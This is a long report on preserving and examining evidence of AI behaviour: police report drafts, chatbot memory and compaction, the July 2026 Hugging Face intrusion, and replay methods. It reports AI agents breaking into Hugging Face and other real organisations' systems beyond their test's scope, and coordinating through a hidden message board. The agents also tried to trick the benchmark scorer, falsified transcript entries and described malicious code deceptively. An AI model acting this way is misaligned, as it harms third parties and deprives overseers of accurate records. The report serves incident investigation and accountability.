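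An Axon product manager said that Draft One does not keep its AI-written drafts "by design", because the company did not want to create more "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. In a statement in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended the design by saying it copies existing practice, in which police save only the final report and not the edits along the way. EFF responds that officers write their own drafts alone, whereas a Draft One report is written partly by an AI that was not at the scene.

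Axon's log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but it did not include the draft. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports officers had written with the program. Axon (2025) has since added usage reports that count each officer's drafts and submitted reports. A police chief can now see who uses the program, but still needs the drafts to find its errors.

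California requires law enforcement agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the requirement into law as Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025 (KVPR, 2025), and it has been in force since January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code. Agencies must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings went into the report. The official report must name the AI program and carry a disclosure and the officer's signature. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* repeats the duty to keep the first draft.

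The law defines the first draft as the initial text that the AI produced alone, so if an officer runs the program twice and works from the second version, the agency apparently has to keep only the first. The section also requires agencies to identify the footage, but does not itself require them to keep it. Outside California, practice is harder to establish. In an undated description of a newer feature, Axon writes that "original drafts" remain unchanged in their source systems. This suggests that some drafts now survive, but it is weak evidence about any particular police force.

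Two Arizona cases show that disclosing AI use in a police report is of limited use to a court without the draft. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that in November 2026 a court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, released a drink-driving suspect after finding no probable cause. According to the police report, the officer had used an AI tool from another company, Truleo, and the narrative was based solely on the officer's account. Because that account was not in the file, Fenzel could not tell how much of the narrative the AI had written and was "unable to meaningfully weigh" it. In a case involving Draft One, he found probable cause for misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight for a similar reason. The missing record hurt the prosecution in these cases, but in others it could hurt a defendant who says that the report is wrong.

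Keeping drafts would also let a department see whether officers correct them. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warns that an officer may check the first few reports closely and then, after dozens that look right, stop reading carefully. A supervisor could compare each draft with the final report to see how much each officer changed and whether the edits dwindled over time.

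### When the recording goes too

A surviving recording makes some errors easy to find. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test in which Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer reviewing the draft caught the mistake by comparing it with the body-camera footage. According to the officer, the woman said in the footage that there had been no threats.

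Medical scribe software similarly listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the doctor's note. If the clinic or the supplier then deletes the audio, nobody can make the same comparison. For example, a doctor might ask whether the trouble is her patient's stomach again, and he might answer "No, chest pain." The software could miss the pause and write "no chest pain", and the doctor could sign the note without noticing. If the patient later disputes the note, he has only his memory as evidence against a signed medical record, because the transcript, if it survives, contains the same mistake. A measured error rate would help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but an average over many recordings cannot show what this patient said.

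Summaries of a model's reasoning raise the same problem. Some developers show users a summary instead of the reasoning trace, usually written by another model. In the insurance case, the summary might read, "Reviewed the documents and found no plumber's report." That sentence fits all three possible causes of the refusal, from a faulty document store to a rule about approved plumbers. The full trace, though not always reliable, might help an investigator tell them apart. With a summary, the investigator also has to allow for errors by the model that wrote it. Investigators who use AI to summarise long transcripts face this risk too, but they can check the original if they still have it.

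### The case for keeping only labels

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels with their employers. Text that a company has deleted cannot leak, and staff cannot browse it. Chappidi and colleagues point out that records kept for accountability often contain information about the people who use a system or are subject to it, so better record-keeping can increase surveillance.

Labels are also far cheaper to study than full conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. A person spending a minute on each conversation would need almost 1,700 hours to read them all, and some of the reading would be distressing.

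Labels and summaries are not perfectly private either. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio, that an attacker who plants conversations in the data can sometimes make the summaries reveal another user's medical history. The attack worked on up to 65% of the invented medical chats they tested. Anthropic considers it impractical because an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing a study's question or dates. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying and failing to identify users from the pilot's results, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover an attacker who can plant conversations. Summaries probably protect most users well, but a company that deletes the original text can no longer check for errors and still carries some privacy risk.

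### Keeping some of the text

A company could keep a sealed sample of its million conversations by picking 10,000 at random, encrypting them, giving the key to an outside body and deleting the rest. If somebody later disputed the published figures, that body could decrypt the sample and check the figures against it. This would distinguish the two cases in the classifier example while exposing 1% of the text. It would do little for the insurance claimant, whose transcript would have a 1% chance of being in the sample.

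Delayed deletion works better for decisions about individuals. The company keeps the full text until the deadline for objections has passed, then reduces it to a label. The vendor's 90-day retention period was too short for the insurance claimant.

In outside re-labelling, independent researchers write a new definition, and the company applies it to the stored conversations and shares only the totals. Anthropic's pilot came close to this and showed that it can work, though the company found it slow and expensive. The pilot had no independent person who could read some of the conversations and check the labels.

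To compare ChatGPT use with people's occupations, OpenAI's study used a "data clean room", a secure system in which neither side could see the other's individual records. A partner had to approve each query, and the system returned no results for groups of fewer than 100 users. Others could adapt this arrangement to let two or three outside readers, bound to secrecy, compare a few hundred randomly chosen conversations with their labels. At a minute each, 500 conversations would take one reader a little over eight hours.

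## What happens to the evidence when a system's memory changes?

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next. An assistant appears to remember because software stores text about the user and later adds some of it to the model's input. Like a label or a summary, this stored memory leaves out detail, but the system keeps using and rewriting it. By the time somebody disputes an action, the memory that influenced it may have changed or been deleted.

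### Types of memory and who controls them

The simplest type of memory is a saved fact, such as that the user is vegetarian. ChatGPT and Claude store these facts separately from the chats they came from. Both can also retrieve passages from past chats that seem relevant.

Agents also write notes for themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code, a programming agent, uses instruction files written by the user and separate notes written by Claude. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, keeps its notes in plain text files. When a session grows too long for the model to process, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction.

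In June 2026, OpenAI began to move ChatGPT from a list of saved facts to a memory that a background process continually rewrites. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says the process draws on many conversations and picks up details the user never asked ChatGPT to remember.

The table draws on the companies' documentation, including OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *Using agent memory*. The last covers Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's agent service.

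| Memory | Who can read it | Who can edit it | Who can export it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | User | User and ChatGPT | User, by copying the text | User; OpenAI may keep a log for 30 days |
| ChatGPT's newer, rewritten memory | User sees a summary | User, through corrections; ChatGPT, in the background | User, by copying the summary | User, but the original chats remain |
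| Claude memory topics | User | User and Claude | User; administrators of business accounts | User; a business account's owner, for all members at once |
| Past chats that Claude searches | User | No separate memory to edit | User; administrators of business accounts | User, by deleting the chat |
| Claude Managed Agents memory | Company that built the agent | That company and the agent | That company | That company |
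| OpenClaw notes | Anyone with access to the files | The same people, and the agent | The same people | The same people, and the agent |
| OpenAI's compacted sessions | Not readable by the customer | Customer passes it on unchanged | Customer, in encrypted form | Customer, for copies it holds |

A person who uses another company's agent has only the controls that company offers. Employees who read the Claude settings page might think they have more privacy than they do. Anthropic says account owners cannot view or edit a member's individual memories, but administrators can export them.

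### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction can remove the one sentence needed to settle a dispute. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. Compaction then drops the instruction and restates the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

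Prohibitions seem especially likely to disappear. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Standard tests would not reveal this, because task scores barely changed when the researchers forced compaction well before the models filled their context windows.

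A summary can also add information that was not in the original history. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to reply to a friend with the film titles the friend requested. The summary records the next step as sending the whole list, so the agent sends titles the friend had not asked for. After compaction, the agent cannot distinguish this invented plan from an established fact.

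To explain either mistake, an investigator needs the text from before compaction and the summary that replaced it. OpenClaw's transcripts mark where compaction happened. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, the company's API instead returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, and developers can drop earlier items to keep requests small. A developer who drops them and keeps no other copy can no longer check whether the instruction about the emails survived.

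Performance gives developers little reason to keep the full text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also tested saving it to a file the agent could consult, which did not consistently beat an ordinary summary. For an investigator, though, that file would be the most useful record of the session.

### Why a memory is weaker evidence than a log

A log entry records an event and normally stays as written, but a memory describes what the system has stored as current fact, so it must change to stay accurate. In OpenAI's example, a memory changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The update is correct and useful, but if the assistant booked the wrong hotel in June, a dispute over the booking would be about the earlier text.

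Memory can also shape an answer without appearing in the chat. ChatGPT may list "Sources" under a response, such as a past chat or a saved memory. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor and that shared links omit it, so a lawyer who receives a link to the conversation won't see the sources listed for the user. The summary of the newer memory is also incomplete. In the Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, Amanda Caswell argues that a wrong assumption the system made is harder to spot than a wrong fact the user stated.

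It is also a problem that the system writes its own memories, because something a model inferred can read like something the user said. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 memories that AI systems had written from two collections of long conversations. They first compared each memory with the passages it cited, then added up to 12 more passages from earlier in the history. The wider search found support for nearly 60% of the memories that had looked unsupported, so the citations were often incomplete. But 17–21% of all the memories remained unsupported.

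Many errors of this kind come from joining true facts. If a user mentions a new job and later a move to Boston, a memory that the user moved *because of* the job adds a cause that nobody stated. Liu and Zhao also asked three models to screen memories before storage, and the models accepted 59–89% of the unsupported ones, depending on the setup. The exact rates are uncertain because models also produced the study's reference labels, but they are high enough that an investigator should not treat a stored preference as the user's own statement.

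### The wrong shoes

In an invented case, a man asks his shopping agent on 12 March to find wide walking shoes in size 44. They are for his father, but the agent stores "Wears wide shoes, size 44" as the man's own preference. On 20 April he asks it to buy him trail running shoes in size 44, and it orders a wide pair from a sale that allows no returns. On 8 May he finds the memory and corrects it to "Wears standard-width shoes, size 44". On 15 June he asks the company behind the agent for a refund, and the company replies that the agent followed his stated preference.

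| Evidence available on 15 June | What it proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chat of 20 April | He asked for size 44 and said nothing about width | Why the agent chose a wide pair |
| Today's memory | The entry now says standard width | What it said on 20 April |
| Versioned memory | The agent wrote the "wide" entry on 12 March, and he replaced it on 8 May | Whether the agent used it for this purchase |
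| Versioned memory and a retrieval record | The agent read the "wide" entry on 20 April, just before it ordered | Whether it would have bought a wide pair anyway |

When the man corrected the entry, he prevented another bad purchase but also overwrote his best evidence. An investigator who saw only today's memory could wrongly conclude that the agent had the right information and ignored it.

If he still has the chat of 12 March, it would show that the wide shoes were for his father. On ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it, so a false memory can outlast the only record that would disprove it.

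Suppose the company had built its agent on Claude Managed Agents. Every change to a memory there creates a new version that later edits cannot alter, and Anthropic records who made the change. The session's tool calls also include the agent's reads and writes, so they would supply the retrieval record.

The retention period is less reassuring because Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days after the agent or a person writes it. For the March entry, that period ended on 11 April, nine days before the purchase. If a memory still exists, Anthropic keeps its recent versions for longer. The man edited the entry only once, so the March text would probably survive. If he had deleted the entry in May instead of correcting it, the March version could have been gone by June. Anthropic advises developers who need a longer history to export it.

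### Rebuilding an earlier memory

The most direct evidence is a snapshot of everything the model received when it acted, including any memory that software inserted. Without one, an investigator has to work from a history of changes and a record of which memories the system retrieved for each answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, recommends that each memory carry its source, time, author, supporting evidence and update history, along with a label marking it as a raw observation, an extracted fact, an inference or a revision. In the shoe case, that label would show whether the "stated preference" the company claimed was recorded as something the user said or as an inference.

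Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined how much of this evidence an investigator could recover from OpenClaw. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions, copied the disk after each one and compared the copies. The session transcripts were the richest source. When the agent used its tools to read or change a memory file, the transcript usually preserved enough text to rebuild an earlier version of the file.

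But OpenClaw does not store the full input it assembles for the model. Its list of the memory files it inserted can be missing or cover only the latest state. Its runtime logs could help fill the gaps, but they last only 24 hours. The transcripts also don't record changes that a user makes directly in a text editor. If the man had corrected his shoe width that way, an investigator would see "wide" in the March transcript and "standard" in today's file, but could not tell from the transcripts whether he made the change before or after the purchase.

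### Tests of versioned memory

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes P-Mem, a system that determines the current value of each fact but also keeps earlier values. Suppose a client's budget is $30,000, a message raises it to $50,000, and the client later says the increase was a mistake. A memory that overwrites old values would have lost the $30,000 figure. A plain archive would still have it, but with no link to the $50,000 figure that replaced it. P-Mem stores that link and can follow it back to the earlier figure.

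A model classifies how each new piece of information relates to the old one. It can replace the old value, mark it as wrong, withdraw it, or keep both values until later evidence resolves the conflict. P-Mem also keeps the observation each value is based on.

| Test | P-Mem | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a value after a mistaken update | 100% | 0% for a memory that overwrites |
| Finding the current value after a series of revisions | 100% | 25% for a system that works it out when asked |
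| Outdated answers after a fact has changed | 10.9% | 19.4% without P-Mem's removal of outdated passages |
| Overall accuracy on questions about long chat histories | 52.6% | 50.8% for the strongest alternative, a difference within the noise |

The first result largely follows from the design, since a system cannot restore a value it has erased. The tests also measured whether an agent could answer correctly, not whether an investigator could settle a dispute. Software may file the same fact under several names, which makes it harder for both agents and investigators to find. On one dataset, P-Mem initially created 346 entries for 239 attributes and needed an extra step to merge duplicates. An investigator who looked up "shoe width" might miss an older entry under "fit".

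Other designs differ in whether they keep their sources. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a system that adds entries without overwriting old ones, reports that Supermemory keeps the source passage, while Mastra rewrites its notes and keeps no source once it has condensed them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, finds that information about sources is usually the first thing lost when a system merges memories. A company that wants to explain its agent's decisions later would need to check whether a memory system keeps sources before choosing it.

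### When the user wants a memory to vanish

P-Mem never deletes anything, so when a user tells an assistant to forget a diagnosis, it keeps the old text and marks it "withdrawn". This makes mistakes reversible, but it's probably not what the user wanted, and a hacker, an employer or an opponent in court might find the diagnosis. The user may also have a legal right to have it erased.

Current products do not always make clear what they delete. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a detail but leaves its source in place. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where it began and any other source that contains it. Other people can also delete memories that the user wants to keep. If the owner of a business account turns off Claude's memory for the organisation, Anthropic immediately and permanently deletes every member's memories.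 Anthropic logs the owner's decision, but not members' edits to their own memories.

Redaction is a partial compromise. On Claude Managed Agents, a developer can remove the text of an old version but keep the record of who changed it and when. In the shoe case, the redacted history would still prove that the man edited the entry after the purchase, but not that the old version read "wide". The company, his opponent in the dispute, would control the redaction.

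Users can copy a system's memory before changing it. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* suggests viewing the memory in settings or asking Claude to write it out word for word. The settings page is the safer source because it doesn't rely on a model to copy the text correctly. Few people will think to make a copy before correcting a detail as minor as a shoe size, and the company could object that the user had altered the copy.

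It would be better to treat correction and deletion as separate requests. Someone who corrects a shoe width wants the agent to buy the right shoes, and probably won't mind if the old entry stays in a restricted history until the deadline for complaints has passed. Someone who deletes a diagnosis usually wants the text gone. The software could offer that person a copy, warn that deletion may make a past decision harder to challenge, and then erase the text.

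## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face pieced together?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the disputes described so far, one company usually held the evidence that the other side needed, but here several organisations each held part of it. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its machines, but could not tell who was running them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but did not connect them with Hugging Face until a week after the intrusion ended.

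The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public uses with more safeguards. The other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it accounted for most of the activity.

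The intrusion was therefore not a failure of a product in public use. If it had been, the evidence would have been split in a similar way, because an agent that acts on another company's systems leaves part of its trail there. But under zero data retention, the developer might have had no transcripts to search.

### Who held the evidence

| Holder | What it had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs of its own servers, and some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox | Whose agents they were, and their reasoning |
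| OpenAI | Transcripts with reasoning traces, messages between agents, security alerts | A full view of the effects on Hugging Face |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | The sandbox, which the agents used as a base | Where the agents came from |
| A storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | An account where the agents left files | How the agents had obtained and used the files |

Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents had got into a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) through a Modal customer's unsecured application and had not broken into Modal's own platform.

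While Hugging Face was shutting the agents out, it retrieved some of their logs from this sandbox. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it recovered about 17,600 actions, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and matched them to its own platform logs. This took some luck, because the sandbox belonged to someone else and the agents could have left nothing readable on it.

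The intrusion is usually dated 9 to 13 July, the dates of the first and last recovered actions. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers in the early hours of 11 July. The earlier actions were mostly preparation on other machines.

### How two investigations became one

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before then. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about network scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Another alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity overloaded the server, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control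 of it. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. It now says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know then how significant the messages were.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to autonomous AI agents, based on more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

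On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, about unusual account activity in the company's research systems. Nothing in it indicated a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders examined files that the agents had stored with Organization 1, found Hugging Face credentials among them and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response to the breach. It told OpenAI that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

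A shared credential alone could have been a coincidence, since two attackers can find the same leaked password. Coincidence was much less likely because the server address and storage account also matched. Each company had only one of the two records behind each match, so neither could have made the connection alone that day. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

### From one agent to about 700

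Hugging Face still referred to "the agent" in the singular in the summary of its detailed timeline, published on 27 July. Its logs recorded commands and the accounts that issued them, but did not directly show how many separate model runs were behind those commands, and the runs shared credentials and tools.

The count changed when outsiders could read OpenAI's records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days working at OpenAI's offices, under terms that allowed OpenAI to redact their report.

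The 1,200 figure is more solid than the 700. It is close to the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found with a plain text search for the board's address, while the 700 depends on a classifier's judgment of whether each agent was attacking Hugging Face or helping others do so.

Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, because the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The reasoning traces suggested that many agents, whose tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, were also looking for information about how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

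Wijk and colleagues had a model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. When asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. The traces suggest that the scorer is the more likely main motive, but not decisively, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

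Their own account also changed as OpenAI gave them more to read.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The main types of message, but not how sophisticated the cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Which agents wrote and read which messages, and how their joint projects developed |

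OpenAI had selected the 285 by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. To find out how much of the attack this selection covered, Wijk and colleagues took 15 random messages about the attack and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They found three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the attack activity.

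The missing 70% led to at least one misreading. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and Wijk and colleagues took it for a stage in a large joint project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the other agents.

### What was still missing

The final evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To test it for gaps, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had a model search the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the agent, or an agent whose script had probably sent the message, but not the moment of writing, and one message remained unexplained.

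From this they estimate that the transcripts capture slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. The sample was only 100, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate of one source of loss gave a consistent result. The test covers only activity that left a message on the main board, and agents sometimes passed files to each other through outside services.

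Some of the activity was missing because software had reset an agent's working environment to an earlier state, which removed the latest part of the transcript. Any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. In one case, the agent later wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for points where the time happened to appear in an agent's transcript, for example because the agent had checked the date on its computer, and assumed that the actions in between were evenly spaced. If the time appeared as 14:00 and then 15:00, with 59 actions in between, they would place the thirtieth at 14:30, though one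 slow command could make that estimate wrong by many minutes.

Wijk and colleagues checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The check somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the known times tend to cluster and estimates are least reliable where there are few of them. The estimates are accurate enough for the larger events. They place the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI's list of events has it at 16:07. But an error of a few minutes could matter a great deal in a dispute about which of two agents acted first.

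OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after agents had obtained administrator access to the server that held it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. They think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered, but cannot rule it out.

Sources differ on whether earlier messages survived. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI's switch to a new server on 6 July wiped the messages on the old board. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, also lists them as deleted. But OpenAI's technical report says the company took the old server offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". The report also quotes a message from 12 May and gives times, to the minute, for several events on the server before the rebuild.

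These statements are compatible if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. The agents would then have lost the messages, but OpenAI might still have them. Wijk and colleagues saw no messages from between 26 June and 6 July, and only one transcript from before the switch, although their agreed period began on 26 June. For the rest, they had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. The old storage could show how much an employee would have learned by looking at the board in early July, which bears on whether OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion.

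Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they noticed were small, obvious tests, but skilful ones would be harder to notice. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. They could both be right if those logs differ from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, but neither report explains the difference. Tamper-evident logging makes later changes to a record detectable, but it would not by itself reveal entries that were false when the software wrote them.

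### When a model from the incident reads the evidence

The transcripts were too long for anyone to read them all. Many contained several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65,000 hours to read, which is more than 30 working years. Wijk and colleagues therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search, classify and summarise them, then read selected passages themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

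GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents. This made three kinds of mistake possible.

The analysis agents sometimes made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The published accounts still disagree on small facts. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14.

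The analysis agent could also favour the agents it was reading about, which could mislead a reader even if no one lied. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

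Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol could deceive the investigators deliberately. During the intrusion, it had worked with other agents on things it had recognised in its reasoning as out of scope, and the investigators worried that reading about this might encourage it to cover for those agents. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

These weaknesses do not affect a text search for the board's address, which gives the same result whatever the model's biases. They most affect findings that something was rare, because a classifier that misses cases makes them look rarer than they are. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and little reasoning about how to deceive people. But an earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified entries, and a later search designed to find them still missed at least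 one known case. The low counts are therefore weaker evidence than one might expect from so many transcripts.

Hugging Face had avoided this conflict of interest, partly by accident. It first sent its logs to commercial models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. It says this approach took hours instead of days and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. GLM-5.2 had no part in the incident, though it can also make ordinary errors.

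The same approach could strengthen the analysis of OpenAI's transcripts. A model from another developer could repeat the main searches, and people could read a random sample of the passages where the two models disagreed. They would also need to read some passages that neither model had flagged, in case both had missed something.

### What Hugging Face could do with its own logs

Because Hugging Face kept its own records, it was able to detect the intrusion, stop it and tell the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI might well have found the connection later, since it had the transcripts and the stolen credentials. But it had not permanently stopped the tests after its earlier alerts, and on 20 July it learned what the credentials meant from Hugging Face's records.

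The logs also let Hugging Face assess the damage itself. It identified which datasets the agents had accessed and found no tampering with public models. With only OpenAI's records, it would have had to trust the company responsible for the intrusion to describe the harm. Having its own logs also let Hugging Face publish first. Forlini pointed out that by 29 July the public had a 23-page account from Hugging Face and seven bullet points of new information from OpenAI. OpenAI's full report came four weeks later.

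Server logs can even provide some evidence of intent. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's account told Forlini that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This suggests the agents were exploring and not trying to cause damage. But it doesn't show what they were looking for, which is why the reasoning traces changed the account of their motive.

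Most importantly, a second set of records can be used to check the first. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) show 7,677 of the recovered actions on 11 July, about twice as many as on any other day. Messages on OpenAI's server also peaked on 11 July. If an agent falsified its own transcript, that alone would not change the log of a Hugging Face server that received the real command.

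Hugging Face's evidence is also open to doubt. Many of its 17,600 actions come from a sandbox that the agents controlled, and the agents had also gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. The strongest test would be to compare the transcripts with the server logs action by action, starting with the transcripts that contain falsified entries. Someone would need both companies' raw records at once to do this. Wijk and colleagues worked from OpenAI's data and relied on the two companies' timelines for technical details of the intrusion.

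## Can an AI system's behaviour be run again to find out why it acted?

The transcripts in the Hugging Face case recorded what the agents wrote before they acted, but a model's written reasoning is not always the real reason for an action. Replay lets an investigator test that reasoning by running the same model again from a recorded point and changing parts of its input to see which changes alter its behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic did this with its own models and withdrew part of a public account it had given about six weeks earlier.

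### How replay works

In a variation on the insurance example, the vendor still has the transcript. It shows that the agent received the plumber's report but refused the claim anyway, and that the system prompt contained a rule to accept reports only from approved plumbers. The rule may have caused the refusal, or the model may have misread the report.

1. The investigator loads the exact model version that refused the claim, with the same settings.
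2. She restores everything the model had received just before it decided: the system prompt, the claim, the retrieved documents, the tool results and any stored memory.
3. She lets the model continue from that point 100 times and counts the refusals.
4. She deletes the rule about approved plumbers, changes nothing else, and runs the model another 100 times.
5. She compares the two counts.

If the model refuses 90 times with the rule and 5 times without it, the rule was probably responsible. If it refuses about 90 times either way, the rule made no difference, and she could next replace a blurred scan of the report with clean text.

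Researchers also call this resampling, because each run draws a new sample of how the model might continue. They can write the start of the model's reasoning themselves, or interrupt a run to ask the model a question.

### Why one rerun proves little

A language model produces text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs from the same point can therefore diverge within a few words. If an agent takes a different first step, it also gets different results back, and the runs diverge further.

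Fixing the random seed removes much, but not all, of this variation. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

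Uncommon behaviour takes many runs to find. If a model abandons an attack in 5.5% of runs, a single rerun will miss that behaviour 94.5% of the time. An investigator needs 53 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The websites and tools that an agent used may also change before anyone reruns it. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, a company must save at least the transcript and snapshots of the file system, and even these may not be enough if the agent used live services. A language model can imitate the services' replies, but it can make mistakes, and the model under investigation may notice the imitation.

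### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

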